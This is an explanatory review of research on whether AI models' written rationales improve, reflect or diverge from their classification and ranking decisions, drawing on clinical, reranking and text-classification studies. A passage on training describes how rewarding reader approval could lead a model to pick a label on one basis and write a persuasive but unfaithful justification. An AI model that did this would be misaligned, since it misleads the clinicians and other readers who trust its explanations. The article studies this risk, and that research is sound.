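# Written reasoning and decision accuracy in AI models: when explanations improve, track or diverge from classifications and rankings

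## Decisions, explanations and how each is measured

AI language models often choose among given options, for example by labeling a record, sorting search results by relevance, or picking the better of two answers. Developers commonly ask them to write reasons before or after the choice. These reasons may improve the choice, describe what produced it, or persuade readers, and they can do any one of these without the others.

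In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the measurements of one intensive-care patient and sampled ten responses, each with clinical reasoning followed by a prediction of whether she would die in hospital. One response cited prolonged ventilation, a fast heart rate, low albumin and a falling platelet count, and predicted death. Another cited her falling need for oxygen, normal kidney function and low lactate, and predicted survival. It also mentioned the low albumin and falling platelets, but described them as mild abnormalities, while the first response described them as markers of multi-organ dysfunction. Both explanations read like competent ward notes. Jang and colleagues do not report what happened to the patient, but one of the two predictions has to be wrong, and a reader cannot tell which from the explanations alone.

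### How a model makes a decision

A discriminative decision is a choice among given options. Language models make these decisions with the same computation they use to write text. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one they compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A developer can get a decision directly by comparing only the logits of the permitted answers.

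Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, used this method to sort search results. Their model receives a query q and a passage P, and the logits of the tokens "true" (relevant) and "false" (not relevant) go through a softmax, a function that turns logits into probabilities:

R = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false))

The decision score, R, depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a gap of 2 in favour of "true" gives 0.88. Sorting passages by R produces a ranking, and applying a threshold of 0.5 produces a label.

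In the reasoning version, the model first writes a rationale r, and the formula stays the same. The logits now depend on q, P and r, so the model conditions on its own text, including any verdict in it. If the model ends the rationale by concluding that the passage is relevant, "true" becomes almost certain. This is one way score saturation arises, where scores crowd near 0 and 1. The result also depends partly on chance, because r is usually a random sample. Over the ten responses for the intensive-care patient, the average probability of death was 0.9, but in one response the model argued for survival and predicted it. A rationale written after the answer can't influence it this way, because the answer token is already fixed.

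A developer can also get a score by asking the model to state a probability in words, or by sampling many answers and counting the share that predict death. Stated probabilities are coarse. When Jang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to state probabilities for 3,228 patients without reasoning, the seven most common values made up 75.3% of its estimates, while the softmax score took 1,375 distinct values on the same patients. Counting sampled answers beat a single stated probability only at around 30 samples per patient.

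### Measuring the decision

Suppose a model gives six patients death scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first and third patients die.

**Accuracy** is the share of correct labels. With a cut at 0.5, the model predicts death for the first two patients and gets four of six right, or 67%. A model that predicts survival for everyone also gets 67%. The problem is worse when the outcome is rare. In P12, a public collection of 11,988 intensive-care stays that Jang and colleagues used, 14.2% of patients die, so predicting survival for everyone is 85.8% accurate. Researchers therefore often report precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags), or their harmonic mean, F1. With the 0.5 cut, all three are 0.5 for the six patients.

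**AUC**, which many papers call AUROC, is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. It doesn't depend on the cut. The six patients form eight pairs of one who died and one who survived. Seven pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 0.875, where chance would give 0.5. Rounding all six scores to 0 or 1 would leave accuracy at 67% but lower AUC to 0.625, because some correctly ordered pairs would become ties. AUPRC, a related measure, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Its chance level is the share of positives in the data, and a common way of computing it gives 0.83 here.

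**Recall at a fixed false-positive rate** suits monitors that must avoid constant false alarms. If a fraud detector screens 1,000 honest messages and 100 fraudulent ones, a 1% limit allows ten false alarms. A detector that catches 60 frauds within that limit has a recall of 60% at a 1% false-positive rate. Two detectors with equal AUC can differ widely on this measure because it depends only on how the frauds compare with the highest-scoring honest messages.

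**NDCG@10** measures a ranking by its first ten places. Each item contributes a gain for its relevance, divided by a discount that grows with its position i:

DCG@10 = sum over i = 1 to 10 of (2^rel_i − 1) / log2(i + 1)

Dividing by the value for the best possible order gives a number between 0 and 1, which papers often multiply by 100. If only one passage is relevant, NDCG@10 is 1 when that passage comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.29 when it comes tenth.

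**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients it scores at 0.8 die. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), partly measures calibration. Lower is better, and the six patients give 0.145. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between confidence and outcome. If a bin holds 100 patients with scores of 0.9 and 60 of them die, its gap is 0.3.

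A model can rank patients well and still give poor probabilities. A forecaster who gave every P12 patient the base rate of 0.142 would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.122, but would have an AUC of 0.5 because all the patients tie. In tests by Jang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b without task-specific training ranked the patients far better than this, with an AUC of 0.812, but its probabilities were worse, with a Brier score of 0.185.

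### Four properties of a rationale

Explanations are harder to measure than decisions, partly because researchers have used terms like "good explanation" to mean several different things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, and much later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the prediction. The paper's example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on another model's decisions. The generator learns to write convincing explanations, but nothing in its training makes them reflect how the other model reached its decisions.

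*Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) describes a medical system with much the same structure. Fine-tuned models decided which of two patients was at higher risk, and the base models then received the result and wrote the reasons. The reasons cited sensible factors such as older age and poor oxygenation, but they would probably have sounded just as sensible if the fine-tuned models had relied on something else. The paper states that the reasons should not be read as causal.

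Jacovi and Goldberg thought that confusing plausibility with faithfulness was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation gives the model's real reasons, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. They also argued that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need them.

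Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. One test deletes the evidence a rationale cites and checks whether the decision changes. Another measures simulatability gain, which is how much better an observer predicts the model's other decisions after reading the rationale. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used deletion on medical exam questions. In one question, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would find low parathyroid hormone, and listed five concepts as its key factors. Removing the heart defect from the question changed the answer, but removing the jaw and palate findings did not. Across six models and 150 questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

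That figure is a rough guide at best. If two findings point to the same diagnosis, deleting either one may change nothing even though the model used both, which makes the rationale look less faithful than it is. If the answer is unstable, almost any edit may flip it, which makes the rationale look more faithful than it is. This might partly explain the study's oddest result, that cited concepts mattered more often behind wrong answers than behind right ones. Other tests have other weaknesses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness measures an open problem, since the proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

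A rationale is valid if its claims and steps are correct, whether or not the model used them to reach its answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for solving the task. A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then answers 54 because of that line has given a faithful but invalid rationale. A model can also reach the right answer despite a false step in its rationale. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a solution in which the model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment and gets the perimeter right. The rationale contains a false step and omits whatever computation corrected it. Barez and colleagues call a rationale faithful only if it is correct and accurately reflects the decision process, so some rationales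 they call unfaithful would count here as invalid.

In medicine, an explanation's validity depends partly on whether the findings it cites are in the patient's record. In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a model with rewards for citing findings that were in the record. They then masked the model's internal representations of the events it had cited and had it respond again. This changed which findings the model cited but had no detectable effect on its answers. The findings may still have mattered, because the model also had a compressed summary of the whole record and could have drawn the same facts from that. The result does show that a finding's presence in the record is no evidence that it influenced the answer, and Shin and Kim claim only that the record supports the cited findings.

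The last property is usefulness to the decision: whether the model decides better with the text than without it. This also can't be judged from the text alone, so it has to be tested by comparison. Jang and colleagues did this on P12 with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model reached an AUPRC of 53.4 (out of 100) when trained to answer directly. Its score fell to 43.1 when it was trained to write reasons for one outcome before answering, even after averaging over ten responses. It reached 56.4 when trained to write a case for each outcome and then answer with no verdict in between. Yet two clinicians who read rationales for 30 patients rated the one-sided kind 4.32 out of 5 for medical correctness, close to the 4.35 they gave the two-sided kind from the fully trained system. The clinicians agreed poorly with each other on correctness, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that the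 two kinds are equally correct.

An explanation can be useful to a human reader even if it reveals nothing about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions.

### From written explanations to reasoning models

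Explanations entered this field largely as training data. In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, which added human-written explanations to a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, and trained models to produce both labels and explanations. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that prompting a large model to write intermediate steps before its answer, which they called chain-of-thought prompting, improved its results in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found the same year that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could be enough. From 2024 developers used reinforcement learning to train models, including OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1, to reason at length before answering. Wu, Xie and colleagues point out in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*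 (2025) that the reported gains came mainly from mathematics, coding and synthetic reasoning problems. Those gains may not carry over to labelling clinical notes or ranking passages.

One question is whether written reasoning improves the decision. Wu and colleagues compared direct answers with chain of thought in 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks, and 82 of the models scored lower when they wrote out their reasoning. The stronger models' scores fell less, and the newest models tested were from 2025.

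Whether the quality of the text indicates the quality of the decision seems to depend on which quality one measures. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between diagnosis scores and reasoning scores for ten models. Some of that correlation was built into the marking, because a rationale scored well only if it closely matched the reasoning of an expert panel, which is hard to do while arguing for the wrong disease. The correlation therefore does not rule out superficial pattern matching, although the paper concludes that it does. In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), an AI judge scored explanations that accompanied a diagnostic classifier. Plausibility averaged 3.85 out of 5 when the classifier was right and 3.25 when it was wrong, which happened in only eight cases. Grounding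 in the retrieved evidence was almost the same whether the classifier was right (3.60) or wrong (3.63).

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that predicting human choices well, narrating them well and explaining them truly are separate claims, each needing its own evidence. The same rule applies to models that explain their own choices. In the study by Jang and colleagues, clinicians gave their highest overall rating, 4.68 out of 5, to rationales from GPT-5.1, compared with 4.48 for those from a much smaller system the researchers had trained. However, the smaller system was better at predicting which patients would die, with an AUPRC of 59.0 compared with 49.3 for GPT-5.1.

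## Theory: how written reasoning could help or harm a decision

A model writing a rationale can draw only on its input, its weights and random sampling, so the rationale can't add new facts about the case. It can still help by letting the model do more computation before it decides. It can also hurt, because the model then bases its decision on one sampled line of argument, which may contain mistakes.

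### The limit on what a rationale can add

Let X be the input, Y the true label and Z the rationale. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures how much X reduces uncertainty about Y. With fixed weights, the model produces Z from X alone, apart from random sampling that has nothing to do with Y. Anyone who already has X therefore learns nothing more about Y from Z, or in symbols, I(Y;Z|X) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information divides what X and Z jointly reveal about Y in two ways:

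I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

Since I(Y;Z|X) is zero and I(Y;X|Z) can't be negative, it follows that

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

This is the data processing inequality, which *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) proves with the same chain rule. The equation also shows that the input and rationale together carry exactly as much information as the input alone. If an intensive-care record leaves a patient's survival uncertain, reasoning about the record will not settle it. The model's weights hold general knowledge, such as what low albumin usually means, whether or not the model writes a rationale. A model that searches for documents partway through can gain information, because it receives new input. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) likewise distinguishes processing fixed evidence from obtaining more through observation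 or independent checks.

Reasoning can help anyway because mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that observer with a restricted family of predictors, V. They defined usable information as the improvement in prediction that X makes possible for this family:

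I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach. Suppose the predictors in V can read English but can't break codes. An encrypted message then gives them almost no usable information about a label, while the decrypted message may give them a great deal, even though both messages have the same mutual information with any label.

A written rationale can help a model by storing intermediate results. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a long sum may be too much for one pass but easy once the model has written out the subtotals. This suggests that written reasoning should help most when the input has enough information to determine the answer but working it out takes several steps. It should help least when the model can find the answer in one pass, or when the input lacks the necessary information.

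### Splitting a large choice into smaller ones

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) offers a theory of how the extra computation helps. It treats a question as a choice among N possible answers, and a chain of thought as a path down a tree with a small choice at each step. Three steps with ten options each can reach 1,000 answers.

The theory starts from the error of a single choice among m classes, for a model trained on D examples:

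E ∝ m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d)

The intrinsic dimension, d, is roughly the number of independent ways in which inputs vary. Adding classes raises the error for two reasons, each contributing a factor of m^(1/d). Each class has fewer training examples, so the nearest example of the right class tends to be further away. The classes are also closer together, so the model's output has to change more sharply between them.

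A direct answer therefore has an error of c·N^(2/d)·D^(−1/d), where c is a constant. With reasoning, the chance of going wrong somewhere is at most the sum over the steps:

E_reason ≤ c · D^(−1/d) · Σ_k m_k^(2/d)

The step sizes m_k multiply to N, so reasoning should reduce error when the product of the terms m_k^(2/d) is larger than their sum. If d is 2, the exponent is 1, so choosing directly among 1,000 answers gives 1,000 units of error, while choosing in three steps of 10 gives only 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. With four answers, the error is 4 units whether the choice is made directly or in two steps of two. Splitting a choice into equal steps can help only if N exceeds 2^d, which is 1,024 when d is 10. Error is lowest with e^(d/2) options per step, and using more steps than this implies raises it again.

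Nadgir and colleagues conclude that reasoning hurts when there are few possible answers, as in most discriminative decisions. But the number of labels may be the wrong measure, because the theory assumes that each class occupies one continuous region of the input space. In a test on images, error rose with the number of classes when each class contained similar things, but stayed roughly flat when the researchers formed classes at random, because a random class is scattered over many regions. A label like "unsafe", which covers threats, malware and much else, may also be scattered. In the paper's synthetic reasoning task, the final answer was always true or false, and the tree came from the many different variables that a question could ask about. So a yes-or-no decision could still benefit from reasoning steps if the model first has to work out which of many situations applies.

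The theory also requires each input to have one correct answer, a condition that fails when two patients with the same record can have different outcomes. The model must already be able to identify the plausible next steps, since the formula covers only the error of choosing among them. Nadgir and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the direct error but then treat the error as equal to that bound, so their comparison is a prediction rather than a proof.

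Some of the predictions held up in small transformers trained on synthetic logic tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, error on two sets of mathematics problems was lowest at intermediate reasoning lengths. Nadgir and colleagues varied the length by changing the instructions, for example by asking the model to check every step twice, so length wasn't the only thing that changed. They don't regard these results as definitive, and they acknowledge that the size of the tree is hard to measure for real tasks, which makes it difficult to use the theory to decide in advance whether a particular classifier should reason.

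### One rationale in place of an average

Reasoning can make decisions worse even if it is right on average. A model could write many different rationales z for the same input x, and its overall probability for label y is an average over all of them:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

A system that writes one rationale, z₁, uses p(y|x,z₁) in place of this sum. Averaged over many sampled rationales, this value approaches p(y|x), but for any one rationale it can be far off.

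Suppose items A and B deserve scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and that a model answering directly gives them exactly those scores. It ranks A first every time. Now suppose the model writes one rationale for each item, and each rationale ends in a firm verdict. A scores 0.99 with probability 0.6 and 0.01 otherwise, while B scores 0.99 with probability 0.4 and 0.01 otherwise. There are three possible results:

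- A scores higher than B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
- B scores higher than A with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
- They tie with probability 0.48.

With ties split at random, A comes first 0.36 + 0.24 = 60% of the time. The average scores have barely changed, at 0.598 and 0.402, but the ranking is now only slightly better than chance.

Label accuracy also falls. If A is truly positive 60% of the time, always calling it positive is right 60% of the time. A verdict that is positive 60% of the time, independently of the truth, is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The Brier score for A worsens from 0.24 to 0.47.

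Averaging the scores from several independent rationales gradually restores the order:

| Rationales per item | Chance that A ranks first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 30 | 94% |
| 100 | over 99% |

The computation needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of rationales, as *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes for majority voting. The system also has to keep each label's share of the votes, because reporting only the winning label would create ties.

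*TrAC* (2026) measured how well the share of votes and other signals distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Agreement among eight sampled responses achieved an average AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.672 for the average log-probability of the tokens in one response. The paper's own method, which adds a short extra answer to a single response, did slightly better than the eight samples, so repeated sampling may not be the only way to recover the lost information. Repeated sampling also cannot correct a mistake that most of the rationales share, because the average then settles on the wrong value.

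The worked example relies on scores that jump to 0.99 or 0.01, and small reasoning models behave much like this. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 reasoned responses per question from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions tested common sense or asked whether a prompt was safe. In 95% to 99.9% of responses, the models gave their chosen label a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text from a different question that argued for the opposite label, the models changed their answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with probabilities close to 1.

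Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the final token only extracts the verdict from the written rationale. Its probability shows how clearly the rationale favours a label, but is weak evidence of whether the label is correct. This explains how scores can saturate even when the model is unsure of the answer. The uncertainty lies in which rationale the model will write, so a score taken after the rationale is written doesn't reflect it.

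AI judges show a milder form of the effect. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked models to score responses from 1 to 9 and examined the probabilities of all nine scores. After rescaling to a range of 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean score, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the single most likely score. The larger gain with the mean fits the idea that reasoning had removed useful information from the spread. Reasoning still helped the smaller judges choose the better of two responses. The study didn't test averages over many reasoned judgments.

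Saturation does no harm if the reasoning really settles the question, as a correct calculation does. It also matters less for labels than for rankings and strict thresholds. Researchers have measured its effects in passage rerankers, and *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) measured them in safety classifiers. Its effect on calibration is less clear. *Reasoning's Razor* cites one study in which reasoning improved average calibration and another in which reasoning models often remained overconfident.

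### How mistakes spread through the steps

So far the rationales have differed only by chance. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, analysed what happens when individual steps go wrong. They gave models transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with altered rules, and asked the models to work out the rules. Their theory describes reasoning as a running estimate m_k of the right answer y*, which each step adjusts:

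m_k = m_(k−1) + γ · [α · (y* − m_(k−1)) + ε_k]

The alignment α, between −1 and 1, is how well the step addresses the remaining error. The noise ε_k is random, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Writing e_k for the error m_k − y* gives

e_k = (1 − γα) · e_(k−1) + γ · ε_k

A well-aimed step shrinks the earlier error and adds a little noise. If α is zero, the earlier error stays and the noise accumulates. If α is negative, each step increases the earlier error. With γ = 0.5 and α = −0.2, for example, the squared error left from the starting point grows by 21% at every step. Under these assumptions, a model whose steps are consistently poorly aimed does worse the longer it reasons.

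Jin and colleagues go further and claim to prove that expected error always falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer. This doesn't follow from their equations. With constant α and γ, and α above zero, the expected squared error after N steps is

E(N) = F + (b₀ − F) · ρ^(2N), where ρ = 1 − γα and F = γ²σ² / (1 − ρ²)

Here b₀ is the squared error at the start and σ² is the variance of the noise. The error moves from b₀ towards the floor F without reversing. With b₀ = 1, γ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and σ² = 0.256, it goes from 1 to 0.42, 0.22 and 0.14, and levels off at 0.1. Each good step shrinks the earlier noise along with the earlier error, so the noise does not grow without limit, as the proof treats it as doing. A curve that turns upward requires a further assumption, for instance that later steps are worse aimed or carry more weight. That may well be true of real models, but it needs its own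 evidence.

The assumption that noise averages to zero is also doubtful. The researchers classified failed reasoning from three models, and misplaced arithmetic was the most common type of failure in every game, at 40% to 61% of failures. One model explained a chess piece's moves by the straight-line distance between squares, when the rule was a straight move followed by a two-square shift. Such errors are consistently biased in one direction. If every step has the same bias μ, the estimate settles at a distance of μ/α from the truth, and adding steps or samples will not remove this error.

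The theory assumes that every well-aimed step receives a new signal pointing towards the right answer. If the steps gradually carried less weight, the estimate could converge on the truth however little the input revealed. This would violate the data processing inequality, by which processing an input cannot add information about the outcome. The theory therefore suits puzzles whose answers are fully determined by the input better than it suits predictions of uncertain outcomes, such as those of patients.

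The experiments support the general worry more than the theorem. On one of the altered chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts stayed below 25%. However, the models differed in more than reasoning, and one of the reasoning models was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When Jin and colleagues gave the reasoning models a template, worked examples and a limit of 1,000 tokens, accuracy on several altered rules rose by 20% to 40%, and in most games they became more accurate than the models that didn't reason. Better steps probably explain part of the improvement, although the template and examples were also new input.

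### What training rewards

Training could in principle remove bad reasoning, but the usual reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. In the setup Yaldiz and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning rewards a response with 1 if the final label is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm compares several responses to the same question. If two out of four are right, each right response receives an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The algorithm applies that advantage to every token in the response, so it reinforces sound and muddled arguments equally if they end in the same correct label.

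The reward can still improve the text indirectly, because valid steps often lead to right answers. This effect should be weaker when it is easier to be right by luck. A worthless rationale gets full reward half the time when there are two equally common labels, but only once in 1,000 attempts when there are 1,000 equally likely answers. The reward is therefore a weaker incentive for sound reasoning in discriminative decisions than in open mathematical problems. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found correct answers resting on invalid reasoning, even without planted hints or altered text. Nadgir and colleagues point out that their theory requires only a tree-like sequence of tokens, so even useful reasoning could be unreadable to people.

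Rewarding explanations that readers like creates a different problem. Readers see the input, the rationale and the decision, but not how the model reached the decision. Two models that write the same text therefore earn the same approval, even if only one used the evidence the text cites. Rewarding approval can encourage valid claims if readers check them, but otherwise it rewards plausibility. A model can then earn rewards for both accuracy and approval by choosing the label on one basis and writing an appealing argument for it on another. In the study by Jang and colleagues, for example, a reward based on the clinicians' correctness ratings would have given two-sided rationales little advantage, even though training on them produced much better predictions.

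Developers can also train the score separately from the text. Yaldiz and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the label probabilities towards an even split whenever the model's answer is wrong. For the smallest model on commonsense questions, this cut expected calibration error from 0.244 to 0.160 and left accuracy at about 74%. They applied the penalty only to the final token and designed it to keep the label that the rationale supports. A model trained this way could argue confidently for a label and then give it a probability not much above chance.

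## Label accuracy with reasoning switched on and off

The most direct test of whether written reasoning improves a decision is to run one model twice on the same items, once answering straight away and once reasoning first, and compare how many labels it gets right. Researchers switch reasoning on by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to the prompt or by turning on the thinking mode of a model trained to reason. One of these methods can raise accuracy on the same tasks where the other lowers it.

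### Two results from 2024

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, scores averaged 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. The researchers didn't count this small difference as a success because reasoning uses more computation, and a fair comparison would give direct answers the same amount.

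"To CoT or Not to CoT?" compared 14 models on 20 datasets with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on school mathematics problems, but by close to zero on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Reasoning mainly helped models carry out calculations, and handing the equations to a solver program worked better still. Some of the apparent exceptions also required more than one step. For example, one set of moral questions in MMLU asks for two separate judgments in a single answer.

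To find tasks where reasoning does harm, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on six tasks from psychology in which deliberation makes people perform worse. Reasoning made the models worse on three of them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes these as judging whether a string of letters follows the hidden rules of an artificial grammar, recognising a face among others that fit similar descriptions, and learning labels that have exceptions. In the first two, the useful information is probably hard to put into words. If a model describes a face as oval with brown hair and then relies on that description, it loses the details that distinguish the face from the others.

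Both studies mostly concern prompted reasoning in models from 2024 or earlier, so they are only a starting point for understanding current models.

### Short texts

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested text classification between December 2025 and February 2026. The abstract counts ten models, but the results cover nine. The models sorted news articles into four topics and questions into six types, and labelled sentences as positive or negative and tweets as ironic or sarcastic. Guo and colleagues compared seven strategies:

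- **Direct:** the model gives only a label.
- **Single chain:** it reasons once and then answers.
- **Voting:** several independent chains vote on the label.
- **Tree:** the model branches into alternative lines of reasoning and follows the most promising.
- **Graph:** as with the tree, but branches can merge.
- **Bagging of cues:** the model combines tentative labels from separate fragments of reasoning.
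- **Long chain:** the model can write up to 2,048 tokens, instead of 512 per call.

The table gives the average macro-F1 over the five datasets for five of the strategies. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. Among the small models, only Qwen3-8B has long-chain results.

| Model | Direct | Single chain | Voting | Tree | Long chain |
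|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 42.3 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 67.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8 | 73.9 | 78.0 | 69.4 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 64.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.8 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 81.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 78.5 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 82.4 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
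| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.0 | 89.0 |

Guo and colleagues say that single reasoning chains and voting typically add 1% to 3% on large models, but their results suggest slightly smaller gains. Across the five large models, a single chain added 0.5 points on average and voting added 1.0. The single chain lowered the score in 10 of the 25 combinations of large model and dataset, and most of its average gain came from DeepSeek-V3.2.

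The tree did much worse, cutting GPT-4o-mini's score on news topics from 82.8 to 48.0 and lowering the average scores of four of the five large models. In one example, it moved an article about wireless internet kiosks in the Indian state of Kerala from science and technology to world news. A reader could defend either label, which may be why exploring alternatives hurts accuracy when the obvious answer is usually right.

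Some of the errors also look like disagreements about labelling conventions. The dataset classifies "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as a question about a human. With reasoning, a model labelled it a request for a description, which is arguably just as sensible. Labelled examples can teach such conventions. Without examples, a single chain of reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on question types from 81.8 to 76.0. With four examples in the prompt, the model scored 85.9 with the chain and 78.3 when answering directly. Reasoning may therefore lower scores partly because the task is underspecified.

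Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more with subjective tasks such as irony and sarcasm, but the largest gains need careful interpretation. Qwen3-8B labelled only 32.1% of the sarcasm tweets correctly when it answered directly, well below chance, and 58.6% with a single chain. Reversing every direct answer would have given 67.9%, so at least part of the gain probably came from correcting a bias towards one label. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.5% to 56.2% on the same tweets with reasoning. GPT-5.2 provides better evidence of a benefit, as it rose from 82.8% to 86.5% with a long chain. But long chains slightly lowered the sarcasm scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max.

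Generating more text did not reliably produce better labels. Qwen3-8B's average score was 65.8 with about 72,000 tokens per run, 78.0 with 582,000 tokens of voting, and 69.4 with 2.2 million tokens of tree search. GPT-5.2 did best with a long chain of about 299,000 tokens, scoring slightly higher than with the graph method, which used almost five times as many. These figures compare different methods, so they don't isolate the effect of length.

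Gemini 2.5 Flash was probably reasoning internally even in the direct-answer condition. The study's efficiency scores imply that its direct answers on news topics used about 191,000 tokens, compared with about 6,700 for Kimi K2. If it was reasoning in both conditions, its results show only the effect of asking for more reasoning.

### Clinical text

The clinical study by Wu and colleagues is larger, and 82 of its 95 models did worse with reasoning. The models ranged from about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the 87 tasks covered nine languages. Many tasks involved classification, such as diagnosing a disease, but others involved extracting events, answering questions or writing summaries. The overall score therefore mixes label accuracy with F1 and with word overlap between the model's text and a reference, so a lower score does not necessarily mean less accurate labels.

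Even strong models lost a little, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 44.8 to 43.3 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. None of the 13 models that improved gained more than 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues tried four rewordings of the prompts on four of the models, and the losses persisted.

However, "reasoning" here meant an instruction to solve the task step by step. Several Qwen3 models appear in the study with their thinking mode both on and off, which allows a second comparison:

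| Qwen3 model | Thinking off, direct prompt | Thinking off, step-by-step prompt | Thinking on, direct prompt | Thinking on, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 30B-A3B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

With the direct prompt, turning on thinking raised every model's score, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Adding the step-by-step instruction lowered the score in nine of ten cases, whether thinking was on or off. The study is therefore good evidence against asking for written steps in clinical text tasks, but it isn't evidence against reasoning in general, because trained reasoning seems to have helped these models.

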